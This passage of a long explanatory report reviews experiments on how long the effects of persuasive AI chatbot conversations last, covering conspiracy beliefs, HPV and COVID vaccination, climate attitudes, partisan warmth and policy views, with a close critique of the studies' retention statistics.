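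The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the researchers included a summary of the known facts in the models' instructions. In 34 conversations, the model used in the Kirk experiment still generated claims that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations did not substantively change the immediate results.

The Trump experiment had 789 participants, but the main results are for the 472 who held a conspiratorial view of the assassination attempt. Their belief fell 7.0 points more than that of a control group that discussed cats and dogs (d = 0.38). Among 1,042 believers in the Kirk experiment, the effect was 7.5 points (d = 0.37). In both experiments, the conversation also reduced belief more than a list of 15 facts about the event did. The effects are about half as large as those for established conspiracy theories.

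In the follow-ups, the team asked people about a new event that had happened since the discussion, rather than the theory they had discussed, so these tests did not measure whether the earlier change in belief had lasted.

About two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on Trump's property and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Of the original believers, 270 answered a survey about the second incident. Those who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of the other group of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). Their odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people were also about half (odds ratio 0.48). The two groups returned for this survey at almost the same rate.

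The researchers wrote in the abstract of an earlier version that treated participants were "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second attempt. That overstates the result, which was half the odds rather than half the probability. For example, if 60% of controls held such a belief, half the odds would mean that 43% of treated participants did, while half the probability would mean 30%. In the current version, the researchers call the evidence for lasting effects suggestive.

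### Two answers from the Kirk follow-up

Two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot people and set a fire at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. The team surveyed 872 of the participants who had believed conspiracy theories about Kirk's death about this new attack, 21 to 31 days after their conversations.

In the assignment comparison, people who had talked with the debunking AI scored only 0.5 points lower on conspiracy beliefs about the church shooting than everyone else did, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. The persistence analysis, however, estimated that 12% of people's immediate change in belief about Kirk had carried over to their beliefs about the shooting, a statistically significant result.

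The two results are compatible. The conversation had lowered belief about Kirk by 7.5 points, and 12% of that is 0.9 points. Judging by the width of its interval, the assignment comparison had a good chance of detecting a true effect only if it was about 4 points or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.9 points would have required roughly 20 times as many people.

This compatibility doesn't show that the conversation caused the 0.9 points. Error in the first rating could again create the link by itself, because people whose first rating understated their suspicion will tend to score higher both on the second rating about Kirk and on the church shooting.

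Unlike the American election experiment, this one had control groups that allowed a partial check. Costello and colleagues found that treated and control participants did not differ significantly in how much of their immediate change carried over. They had expected this because they think any change of belief should persist to some extent, whatever caused it. But about half of the controls had only talked about cats and dogs, so much of the change in the controls' beliefs was probably noise. If noise predicts later beliefs about as well as persuasion does, the 12% is weak evidence of lasting persuasion.

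The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the treatment's later effect works through the immediate change in belief, and found a significant indirect effect of 0.8 points. This result is also inconclusive, because the calculation multiplies the randomised effect on immediate belief by the same uncertain link between immediate and later beliefs. Costello and colleagues treat the persistence results as "merely suggestive".

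The follow-up also asked about other popular conspiracy theories, such as secret groups controlling world politics. The assignment comparison showed a reduction of 3.3 points, which was barely significant. The people who returned seemed to differ between the groups in how they had responded to the conversation. When the team reweighted the sample to account for this, the reduction fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

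Talking about Kirk probably had little or no effect on what people believed about the church shooting. How long they remained less suspicious about Kirk's death is unknown.

### An independent test on election rumours

The closest thing to an independent test of durability uses a different method, called prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave registered voters AI-written rebuttals of election rumours before showing them articles that contained the rumours. Some voters read the rebuttal as an article, while most discussed it with a chatbot.

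The experiment had 5,432 participants in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, and 4,385 of them took part again after it. Those who received rebuttals were less confident in the rumours than a placebo group, both immediately and at the follow-up. Rebuttals in articles worked about as well as those from the chatbot. People could take part without believing any of the rumours, so the result doesn't show that committed believers stay persuaded.

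| Study | Time to follow-up | Belief measured at follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 experiment | Two months | The theory discussed | About 100% of treated participants' initial fall |
| Rabb and colleagues | 35 to 44 days | The theory discussed | 49% by persistence coefficient; 80% of treated participants' initial fall |
| Costello and colleagues, Trump | About two months | A later attempt on Trump | Retention not measured; about half the odds of conspiracy belief |
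| Costello and colleagues, Kirk | 21 to 31 days | A later church shooting | Retention not measured; 12% carry-over by persistence coefficient, no significant effect by assignment |
| Linegar and colleagues | One to three weeks | Election rumours | Confidence in rumours still lower than in the placebo group |

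## Vaccines and climate change

In Linegar and colleagues' test on election rumours, a written article worked about as well as a chatbot. Whether the same is true of vaccines matters to public health agencies, because they already publish leaflets and web pages that cost almost nothing to reproduce. A chatbot is worth adding only if it persuades people whom the leaflet doesn't, or if its effect lasts longer. One trial compared the two for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical and other cancers. The researchers surveyed the participants twice more in the following weeks.

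### HPV vaccination after 15 and 45 days

For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 who had not received the HPV vaccine, or whose vaccination status the parent did not know. Parents rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within 12 months on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.

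About a week later, one group of parents received no message. Another read 589 to 680 words of material from their own country's health agency, which stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The model received each parent's most important reason for not vaccinating so it could respond to it. One version wrote in its usual style, often in paragraphs and bullet points, and the other wrote conversationally, with at most three sentences per message.

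The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with parents who received no message.

| | Right after | 15 days | 45 days | Retention at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 44% |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) | 31% |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) | 35% |

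*JAMA Network Open* published the trial in 2026 as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. According to the abstract, neither chatbot raised intentions at 45 days, while the official material still had a modest effect. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, goes a little further, saying the effect of reading a health agency's web page lasted longer.

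At 45 days, the official material's effect was statistically significant and the chatbots' effects were not, though the usual-style chatbot narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.053). This doesn't quite establish that the official material's effect lasted longer, which requires comparing the chatbots with the material directly. Parents who had read the material were 2.2 points ahead of those who had used the usual-style chatbot and 2.9 points ahead of those who had used the other one, but neither difference was significant. Reliably detecting a 2.2-point difference would take roughly seven times as many parents.

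It is also doubtful that the chatbots' effects had disappeared. The two chatbots had an average effect of 3.3 points at 45 days, which by a rough calculation is at the edge of statistical significance. The official material had the best estimate at 45 days and the highest retention, so there is no sign that a conversation makes the change more durable. But the trial was too small to show that the material's effect outlasted the chatbots'. Sehgal and colleagues recruited fewer parents than planned and therefore urge caution about the 45-day results.

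The trial's two follow-ups also give some idea of how the effects faded. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 15 days. Over the next 30 days, the estimated effect of the official material barely moved, and those of the chatbots changed by less than a point. The intervals are wide, but the effects seem to have dropped quickly and then leveled off rather than declined steadily.

The abstract reports standardised effects, which make the decay look steeper. The official material's standardised effect fell from 0.53 to 0.17, so 32% of it remained, compared with 44% of the effect in points. A standardised effect is the difference in points divided by the spread of people's answers, which was larger at follow-up.

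Dropout mainly affects the chatbot results. About 81% of parents in the chatbot groups gave a rating right after the session, compared with 90% of those who received no message. Seventy-two parents in the chatbot groups opened the survey and left before giving that rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. At 45 days, 893 parents (69%) answered. Sehgal and colleagues replaced missing answers with predicted ones, which assumes that missing parents would have responded much like similar parents who stayed. If the parents who left the chatbot groups were less persuaded than similar parents who stayed, the chatbots' true effect is smaller than the table shows.

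### Why the control matters

"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Guntuku told Penn Engineering, and the trial illustrates why. Compared with the no-message group, a three-minute chat raised parents' intentions by 12 points. But the official material, an existing web page, also raised them. Compared with that material, the usual-style chatbot was 1.4 points behind, well within chance, and the short-message chatbot was 5.1 points behind, a significant difference.

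A leaflet is also a better control for demand effects. Its readers can guess what the researchers hope to hear as easily as chatbot users can, so comparing the two groups should cancel out much of any bias from participants wanting to please the researchers.

Other trials have had results more favorable to chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4-based chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did. But the parents spent much longer with the chatbot, which may explain the difference, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

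*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a much larger comparison. In October 2025, the researchers recruited 7,368 Americans. Each talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a CDC brochure about it, or talked with the model about something unrelated. Talking about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points, and the brochure raised them by 8.0. For daughters, the effects were 7.7 and 5.5 points. Neither difference between the chatbot and the brochure was significant.

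In an exploratory analysis, the conversation was more likely to produce increases of more than 30 points. This could matter because moving one parent from 30 to 70 probably leads to more vaccinations than moving ten parents by four points each. However, some participants did not yet have children, so their answers were about a decision many years away. The trial measured intentions only before and after the session.

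Participants in these experiments give the leaflet more attention than most people give a health agency's website. Sehgal and colleagues kept the official material on the screen for three minutes, and 98% of the parents who answered said they had read it carefully. Parents chose to spend about 70 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the material. A chatbot that is no more persuasive per reader than a leaflet could still do more good if more people were willing to use it, but a trial that requires everyone to take part can't measure this.

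### COVID-19 vaccines after a month

In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, researchers gave 743 vaccine sceptics either a fact sheet that rebutted common myths or a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation lowered confidence in sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and intentions to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%. The fact sheet's effects on both were below 1.9%. Regression to the mean should affect both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

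The advantage was limited to some outcomes. Both approaches reduced agreement with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines by more than 6%, but neither significantly changed people's broader scepticism about vaccines. ChatGPT worked best on people who doubted the vaccines were effective and had little effect on those who distrusted institutions. A month later, its effect on intentions to refuse the vaccine had weakened.

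In both this study and the HPV trial, intentions to vaccinate shifted after a few minutes of conversation, then moved at least partway back within weeks. The results differ on whether a chatbot has a larger immediate effect than written material.

Chatbots can also have unwanted effects. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports on trials with 2,045 people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants were either older people or guardians of children, and the older people or children were unvaccinated or had delayed a dose. Results were mixed after a week of using a vaccine chatbot. Among guardians of children in Thailand, 4% of chatbot users had lost confidence in the vaccine's effectiveness, compared with 17% of non-users. But in Hong Kong, 26% of guardians who used the chatbot had become less willing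 to accept vaccination for their children, compared with 12% of those who did not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the trials compared several groups and outcomes, but they are still a reason not to assume that chatbots are harmless.

### Climate scepticism and willingness to act

Studies of attitudes to climate change measure at least two things: whether people believe that humans are warming the planet, and whether they are willing to do or give up anything because of it. These can change separately, and many people accept the science but do nothing about it.

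Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, covered both skepticism and inaction by asking participants to describe their main reservation about climate change. Of the 1,947 people who had one, only 15% gave the most common reservation, that climate change has natural causes. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic cost of climate policies. The average effect on reservations is therefore weak evidence about belief in human causes specifically.

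One group discussed their reservation with a language model meant to address it. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. A third group also talked with it about an unrelated topic, then read about the scientific consensus on climate change, a standard message in climate communication.

The tailored conversation made people significantly less convinced of their reservations, but the consensus message did not. Both improved general attitudes towards climate action, though the conversation improved them more, especially willingness to make sacrifices. The conversation substantially weakened Republicans' reservations, but less than those of Democrats and Independents. About 35% to 40% of the conversation's effect remained after one month. That range is for the overall effect, so the effect on willingness to make sacrifices may have lasted better or worse.

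The consensus message was a weaker comparison than the HPV leaflet. Knowing that scientists agree about the cause of warming might reassure someone who thinks it is natural, but it doesn't address the concerns of someone who already agrees and feels helpless or expects to lose a job. The result shows that a conversation about someone's own objection works better than a general message about a different one. A harder test would compare the chatbot with short articles written for each common reservation, and the chatbot might not do better.

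In 2025, Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland published *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism* in *Nature Climate Change*. Conversations with ChatGPT changed sceptics' views, but the effects were small, inconsistent and tended to shrink over time, according to *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, a Scimex summary for journalists.

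The effect faded in both studies, but the conversations seem to have worked less well in Queensland to begin with. Czarnek and colleagues found that people's beliefs before the conversation made no significant difference to how well it worked. At least for the immediate effect, this counts against the explanation that committed sceptics are harder to persuade than people with assorted reservations.

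*Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* provides some direct evidence that support for action can change even when belief does not. Participants, who received course credit, talked with ChatGPT about flu vaccination and climate change. Their average score for climate misconceptions was 2.20 both before and after the conversation, but their support for climate action rose from 5.58 to 5.81. On flu, misconceptions decreased and attitudes improved. The climate misconception score started lower than the flu score, so there may have been less to correct. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

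Conversations can also change the views of people who do not enjoy them. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes an earlier experiment with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. People who agreed least with the scientific consensus on climate change, or with the Black Lives Matter movement, rated the chatbot at least half a point lower than others did on a five-point scale. Still, the views of those most sceptical about climate change shifted by about 6%. They are unlikely to have changed their answers as a favour to a chatbot they disliked, but they may still have wanted to help the researchers.

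### Did anyone act differently?

These climate experiments show effects on beliefs, attitudes and stated willingness. Vaccination is a behavior that researchers can check, and they have tried to do so in several trials.

Sehgal and colleagues asked parents at each follow-up whether their child had received the HPV vaccine. By day 45, 82 parents across the four groups had reported a vaccination, and no group differed significantly from the parents who received no message. With so few vaccinations, the trial could have missed a large effect, although the result is usually reported as no effect. Compared with no message, the odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high after the usual-style chatbot (interval 0.89 to 3.31) and 1.57 times as high after the official material (0.82 to 3.03). Both intervals include a small decrease and a tripling of the odds.

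The team also let parents donate part of their payment to an immunisation charity, and the different groups donated at similar rates. American parents could click a link to book a vaccination at a pharmacy, but too few clicked for a useful comparison, and none of those who had read the official material did.

A trial in Hong Kong measured vaccination itself. Scimex's *A 'hybrid' AI chatbot may help boost pneumococcal vaccine uptake* reports that it included 374 people, who were aged 65 or over and had no record of vaccination against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia. According to Drug Topics (2025), the chatbot assessed how ready each person was to be vaccinated and sent messages tailored to that readiness at the start and after one, two and three months. The comparison group received a standard online programme, also through a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues cite the trial as evidence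 of higher uptake, but point out that the system relied partly on fixed rules and was part of a structured health service. The trial is better evidence about months of tailored messages than about one conversation with a language model.

The best evidence on recorded vaccinations comes from China. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The researchers randomised whole classes. In half, parents could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. Its answers, which included where to get the vaccine and how to book, came from a database that public health experts had checked. The other parents received only the usual local promotion.

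After the two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Hou and colleagues used official records to confirm the completed vaccinations, 17 in the chatbot group and one in the control group. Most of the difference came from bookings, which parents reported themselves. There were 75 in the chatbot group and 24 in the control group.

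The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. The share who said they were willing fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Confidence in the vaccine did not change significantly more in the chatbot group than in the control group. About three quarters of the parents were already willing before the trial began, so the chatbot probably helped some of them go ahead with vaccination. Nearly half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the control group. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial were far more reluctant and may have needed persuading first.

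It is harder to say how much of this was due to conversation. Parents typically opened the chatbot once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about the minimum length in the other HPV trial. But the organisers also sent them the link every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders alone may have raised interest in the vaccine. The control group received neither reminders nor a leaflet. A text message with the address of the nearest clinic might have had much of the same effect.

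The trial stopped after two weeks, but the wait for the vaccine version most parents preferred is often six months or longer. How many of the 75 bookings led to a vaccination is unknown.

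## Political and moral attitudes after a week to ten months

Unlike vaccinations, political and moral attitudes leave no official record, so researchers have to ask people again to find out whether a change has lasted. They have done this from one week to ten months after the conversation. In every political experiment with a retention figure for its main outcome, more than half of the chatbot's effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

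### Warmth towards the other party after a week

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) had the shortest follow-up and measured feelings toward the other party rather than opinions about policy. American partisans talked with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party and had no instructions to persuade them. In one experiment, Democrats posed as policy researchers and spent ten minutes finding out how a "Republican" thought about environmental policy. Afterwards they rated Republicans at 29.2 on a warmth scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17.0 among Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who had played Space Invaders.

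There was some reason to expect this warmth to last, because it seemed to come partly from learning about the other side's views. In another of the team's experiments, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately favoured them. The conversation made people's estimates of the other side's views more accurate, and those whose estimates improved most also warmed most.

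In a new sample of 1,104 Democrats, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations right after the conversation to 0.05 a week later, about 11% of its original size and no longer statistically significant. When Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled this sample with the earlier one, the effect after a week was 0.12 and significant, so the earlier participants must have kept more of their warmth. The pooled effect was still only about a quarter of the immediate one. The remaining effect was mostly among the most extreme partisans.

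### Moral values after two weeks

There is much less evidence on moral questions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* included only 47 people in its follow-up after about two weeks. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for an average change is about ±0.29 standard deviations, which is precise enough to show that a large effect has not vanished but not to measure how much of it remains. If the immediate effect were half a standard deviation, for example, the follow-up could not distinguish 60% retention from 90%.

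The effect of the dialogue meant to increase intellectual humility also showed no fading after two weeks, but that estimate was imprecise too. Neither result is strong evidence that changes in moral attitudes last longer than changes in political ones.

### Policy views after a month

The largest of the one-month follow-ups is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. British adults talked with GPT-4o, which tried to move them towards a given position on a political issue using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as storytelling or supplying facts. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average across the project's experiments. The first round of conversations, called chat 1 in the paper, covered ten issues taken from opinion polls, while chat 2 covered a much wider range. Some people in the first round read a 200-word persuasive message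 written by GPT-4o instead of having a conversation.

The retention figures for the two chats are the same in the published paper as in the July 2025 preprint. The supplement contains the effects used to calculate them and a result for the written message. All effects are percentage-point differences from a control group. The retention ranges are the ends of the follow-up interval divided by the immediate effect, so they are slightly too narrow.

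| | Right after | One month later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, chat 1 | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% (24% to 48%) |
| Conversation, chat 2 | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% (32% to 51%) |
| Written message | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% (25% to 74%) |

These figures compare people by the group they were assigned to, and both columns include only people who answered at both dates. This makes them much more reliable than a persistence coefficient. All three effects at one month are clearly above zero.

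One of the main findings of the paper in the last row is that a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which tailored its arguments, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message that could be read in a minute, a lead of 2.9 points. In the same analysis, that lead shrank by 2.8 points (interval 0.5 to 5.2) over the following month, leaving almost no difference between the two. The follow-up is too imprecise to rule out a lead of about a point for either one.

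This resembles the HPV trial, in which an official web page did at least as well as a chatbot after 45 days. If conversation mainly increases the part of the effect that fades, a single chatbot conversation may have about as much lasting influence as reading a good leaflet once.

### Candidate preferences after a month

The often-quoted figure that a third of an AI's effect on voters lasts for a month comes from the American election experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). It is based on a persistence coefficient of 0.34, but a comparison of the assigned groups after a month found no significant effect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the effects at that time as weaker but still evident, which only the coefficient supports.

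The effects were small to begin with. Using the coefficient, Lin and colleagues estimate that 0.82 points (0.44 to 1.38) of the difference between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups remained on the 100-point scale of candidate preference. Retention of an effect this small is very hard to measure, as their results for voting intentions show:

| Difference between the groups in | Right after | More than a month later |
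|---|---|---|
| Intention to vote for Harris | 3.06 (1.75 to 4.37) | 2.97 (0.44 to 5.50) |
| Intention to vote for Trump | 2.22 (1.01 to 3.42) | 0.04 (−2.55 to 2.64) |

If the estimates are taken at face value, almost all of the effect on intentions to vote for Harris lasted, and almost none of the effect on intentions to vote for Trump did. These estimates come from the same conversations in the same experiment. Arguments for Harris may have had a more lasting effect than arguments for Trump, but the intervals are so wide that chance is a simpler explanation. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and someone quoting only one row could support nearly any view about persistence.

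Removing the control for people's starting ratings raises the coefficient from 0.39 to 0.55 for Harris supporters' likelihood of voting and from 0.44 to 0.56 for Trump supporters', although the supplement states that results are "virtually identical" without it. For candidate preference, the supplement gives 0.72 (0.43 to 1.16) without the control, but this is probably a copying error, because exactly the same numbers appear a few paragraphs earlier as the result of a different analysis. None of this changes the main estimate of 0.34, but it shows that the coefficient depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the regression, as one would expect if errors in the first rating affect it.

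Lin and colleagues followed up only their American experiment, which had the weakest effects on voting intentions of the three. They could have learned more from a follow-up in Canada or Poland. In Canada, the conversations shifted intentions to vote for Mark Carney by 8.4 points and for Pierre Poilievre by 9.8. In Poland, the shifts were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Effects of that size would still be fairly easy to detect if they shrank by half.

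### A follow-up in disguise

Participants in most of these experiments could easily have recognised the second survey as a follow-up to the first, and anyone who remembered giving an answer to please the researchers might have tried to stay consistent with it. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, took unusual care to prevent this.

In December 2024, 811 Americans gave their views on support for Ukraine using a scale from 1 (end all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), with 4 meaning keep support as it was. Walter excluded people who chose 4. The rest talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued for moving to the middle of the scale, using arguments that Walter had fact-checked. In the control group, it discussed Ukraine without trying to change anyone's mind.

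Walter later invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey. It came from a different researcher account, had a new layout and colours, and placed filler questions around the one about Ukraine. About 70% of the original participants took part, on average 29 days after the first survey.

The conversation moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control conversation did, and the effect was still statistically significant a month later in a survey that participants did not know was a follow-up. Because they had no reason to repeat an earlier answer for the researcher's benefit, this is some of the best evidence that a short conversation can change people's political opinions for a month, and not just what they tell the researcher.

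The effect was 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, equivalent to 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although Walter's abstract describes it as a reduction in polarization of about 20 percentage points. Most people in both groups did not change their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. The instructions for the control conversation were to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinion, which could have widened the difference between the treatment and control groups. This probably mattered little, because the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group.

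Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders and with a written list of the same arguments. None of the three moved people significantly further towards the middle than the others. As in the British experiment, a chatbot seems to have little advantage over a decent piece of text.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could outperform skilled human persuaders. Earlier comparisons had mostly used ordinary survey takers, who have little experience persuading strangers and little reason to try hard. The team therefore ran three experiments on political attitudes with increasingly strong human persuaders, several of whom had a good deal of money at stake. The people being persuaded chatted by text and did not know whether their partner was human.

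The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All were told to persuade by providing information, the most effective strategy in the 2025 experiments.

Study 1 used three groups of people. The first was 132 ordinary survey takers. The second was 87 people hired from among the best performers in a four-round tournament, in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy positions by voting for those they expected to argue best, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI, and the top performer in each group won £1,000.

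In Study 3, the opponents were 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations for various causes. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

The table shows each group's immediate effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and the size of the AI's lead.

| Human persuaders | Number | Immediate effect | AI's lead |
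|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey takers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skilled debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary people, but even the best individual human in the first two studies had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

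The coaching took place in Study 2. Debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them question the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They came back writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. (The table's 4.1-point lead comes from a comparison within Study 2. The equivalent lead over the debaters before coaching, within Study 1, was 6.0 points.)

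Limiting the AI's speed and length closed the gap. In Study 1, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Study 2 included an AI that had to write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, and its effect differed from that of the coached debaters by 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across humans and AI systems, those that made more claims were consistently more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

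The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write quickly. No person can write 294 good words in under a second, even with practice. This also limits the result to typed conversation, because a canvasser can talk much faster than anyone can type, and the team did not test speech or face-to-face meetings.

### The same people five to ten months later

The September 2026 follow-up took place a median of ten months after the conversation for Studies 1 and 2, and five months after it for Study 3. The earlier follow-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues cite took place after only one and two months.

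The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had therefore fallen from 5.6 to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), which means that people whom an AI had tried to persuade were still, on average, slightly closer to the position it argued for than people whom a human had tried to persuade. This remaining lead is the most secure of the long-term results because it comes from directly comparing two large groups and does not depend on the much smaller control group.

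The AI's own effect is less certain, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points. Dividing both ends by the immediate effect of 12.9 points gives retention of 3% to 26%, with 14% as the best estimate. The upper end of 3.3 points is not far below what the 2025 experiments found after one month. Saying that 14% of the effect lasts for ten months is therefore much too precise, and the figure also combines people at five months with people at ten.

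Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up (publish a plan for it before collecting the data). But they analysed it with the preregistered models from the original experiments, which left them less freedom to choose a favourable method.

People could take part more than once, which complicates the follow-up results. The three studies included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. Each person's conversations within a study covered different issues, but all three studies used the same ten, so someone could be in the control group for an issue in one study and discuss it with a persuasive AI in a later one. At the follow-up, this person would count as a control despite having heard the AI's case, which would make the AI's lasting effect look smaller than it was. Repeat participants could equally have grown wary of persuasion. Repeat participation does not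 explain the AI's immediate lead, which was also present in people's first sessions, but how it affected the follow-up remains unclear.

The team's fourth study, on donations to charity, found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### How fast do the effects fade?

In the simplest model of decay, an effect loses the same share of what remains each month. If r is the share left after one month, rⁿ is left after n months. The half-life, the time it takes for half the effect to disappear, is log(0.5) ÷ log(r) months.

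The 2025 experiments give r values of 0.36 and 0.42, which imply half-lives of 21 and 24 days. The table shows how much of the attitude change should remain at later dates if these rates hold. The bottom row instead uses the monthly rate that would leave 14% after ten months.

| Share kept each month | After one month | After five months | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
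| 42% | 42% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 82% | 37% | 14% |

At the decay rates from the 2025 experiments, an immediate effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.002 points in ten months, which is too small for any survey to detect. But Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 1.9 points.

A single constant rate can't explain both sets of results, even allowing for the wide interval around the 14%. The lower end of that interval is 3%, more than twice the 1.3% that the slower of the two rates predicts after five months, and most participants waited longer than that.

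The effect may fade quickly for a few weeks and slowly after that. Both results would fit if 14% of the effect were permanent and the rest decayed with a half-life of between two and three weeks, leaving about 40% after one month. Given how uncertain the 14% is, that half-life could be anywhere from about 10 to 23 days.

Differences between people would produce the same curve, even if each person's opinion didn't have a temporary part and a permanent part. If a third of the initial effect comes from people who keep 90% of their remaining change each month, and the rest from people who keep only 15%, then 40% of the total is left after one month and 12% after ten. The people who forget quickly account for nearly all of the early loss. After that, the average reflects those who were properly convinced. The small remaining effect might therefore consist of substantial changes in a minority,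 while most people are back where they started. An average of 1.9 points can't distinguish this from a small lasting change in each person.

Alternatively, the experiments may differ in something that affects persistence. The 2026 experiments used newer models that always argued with facts, while in 2025 GPT-4o used one of eight strategies chosen at random. The 2026 conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of nine, and had a larger immediate effect. Debaters had picked their issues for being easy to argue. Any of these differences might have made the effect last longer. It could then have declined steadily, with a half-life of about three and a half months, without a rapid early loss.

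Changes in policy views seem more likely to fade quickly at first and then slowly than to fade with a steady half-life of three and a half months. In the HPV trial, nearly all of the decline came in the first 15 days. The increase in warmth towards the other party mostly disappeared within a week. These are different kinds of attitude, so they are only indirect evidence about policy views, but both faded much faster early on than a steady half-life of that length would predict. Such a half-life would also mean that retention at one month had doubled between the two British projects, from about 40% to 82%, even though both used the same kind of participants and the same measure of attitudes.

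A survey one month after the 2026 conversations would have helped to settle whether the effect fades quickly and then levels off or decays steadily. About 5 of the original 12.9 points should have remained in the first case, and between 10 and 11 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues could easily have told these results apart, but their only follow-up came months too late to do so.

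## Why some changes last longer than others

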